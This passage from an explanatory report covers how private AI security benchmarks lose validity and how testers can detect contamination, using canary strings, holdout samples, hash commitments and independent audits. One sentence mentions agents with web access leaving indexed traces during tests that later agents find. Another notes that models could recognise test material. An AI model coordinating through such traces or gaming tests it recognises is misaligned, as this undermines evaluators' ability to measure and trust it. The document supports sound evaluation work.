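A private test set gradually loses its value, most obviously through publication. Quesma has published all of BinaryAudit to let others reproduce the results, so later models may train on the tasks. Restricting downloads offers limited protection, because anyone with access can upload a copy. Han and colleagues found such copies of restricted tests.

Testing a commercial model also sends the samples to its developer. Dozono and colleagues used commercial services under contract with CQSE. A contract can forbid training on the inputs, but the customer can't easily verify that the developer complies. Testers can avoid sending samples to the developer by running open-weight models on their own computers, but some models are available only as a service. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* warns of another risk, that an agent with web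 access can leave traces during a test that search engines index and later agents find.

Repeated use makes a private test set less reliable, even if no sample leaks. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same set and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck on those particular samples.

Testers can slow or detect contamination in several ways. A canary string is unique random text that the tester puts in every document of a test. Developers can search for it and exclude those documents from training. If a model later completes the string when given its beginning, it has probably trained on one of those documents. Han and colleagues found copies of public tests from which someone had removed the canary, so a document without one may still come from a test. In a malware test, the canary belongs in the answer key and documentation, because putting it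 in the sample would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

A tester can check whether samples have leaked by keeping some unused for a year, then running a new model on both those and the regular ones. A higher score on the regular samples suggests that they have leaked, if the tester assigned samples to the two groups at random. With small sets, this method can detect only large differences. For example, with 100 samples in each group and scores near 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points.

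Replacing samples on a schedule limits how long each one is in use. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test of search agents that keeps adding new questions because the answers to old ones end up in later models. Replacing five purpose-built programs a year would take about 1,300 hours of expert work at SRE-Bench's rate. The new programs may also differ in difficulty, so the tester should run the same models on the old and new ones before switching.

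### Checking a result that nobody else can reproduce

A hash commitment lets outsiders confirm later that the tester didn't change the samples or answers after seeing the results. Before the test, the tester computes

c = H(r ‖ x)

for each item and publishes c. Here x is the sample together with its answer key, r is a long random number, ‖ means joining the two, and H is a hash function. When the tester retires the item and releases r and x, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c. The random number matters because, without it, someone who already had the sample could guess the answer key and confirm that the sample was in the test.

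Someone other than the tester should choose which items to reveal, preferably at random. If 10 of 100 answer keys were wrong, revealing 20 items at random would expose at least one error about 90% of the time. But a commitment doesn't prove that the samples stayed secret, that they are typical of real malware, or that the tester reported the scores correctly.

Outsiders with limited access can check some of this. Dozono and colleagues offer TS-Vuls to individual research groups but don't publish it. Spence and colleagues keep their programs private and run other researchers' models on request. A researcher could test such a service by submitting models with predictable scores. For instance, in a yes-or-no malware test, a model that labels every file malicious should detect all the malware and flag every harmless file.

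CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative part of a test and keeping the rest secret, so that readers can see whether the agent traced the code or searched for the answer. The description of a test can also leak information, so Spence and colleagues checked their paper for this. They hid the program-specific details in each paragraph and asked a small model to recover them from the compiled programs. They published only details that the model could find within 200 requests.

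Independent checks are especially valuable here because the testers often have a stake in the result. Microsoft tested its own product, two of the researchers behind TS-Vuls work for CQSE, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top places, co-wrote SRE-Bench. The strongest check would be for another organization to run the same models on its own private set of samples. The scores would differ because the samples would, but if models again did much worse on private code than on public code of similar difficulty, the gap would be less likely to come from the peculiarities of one codebase.
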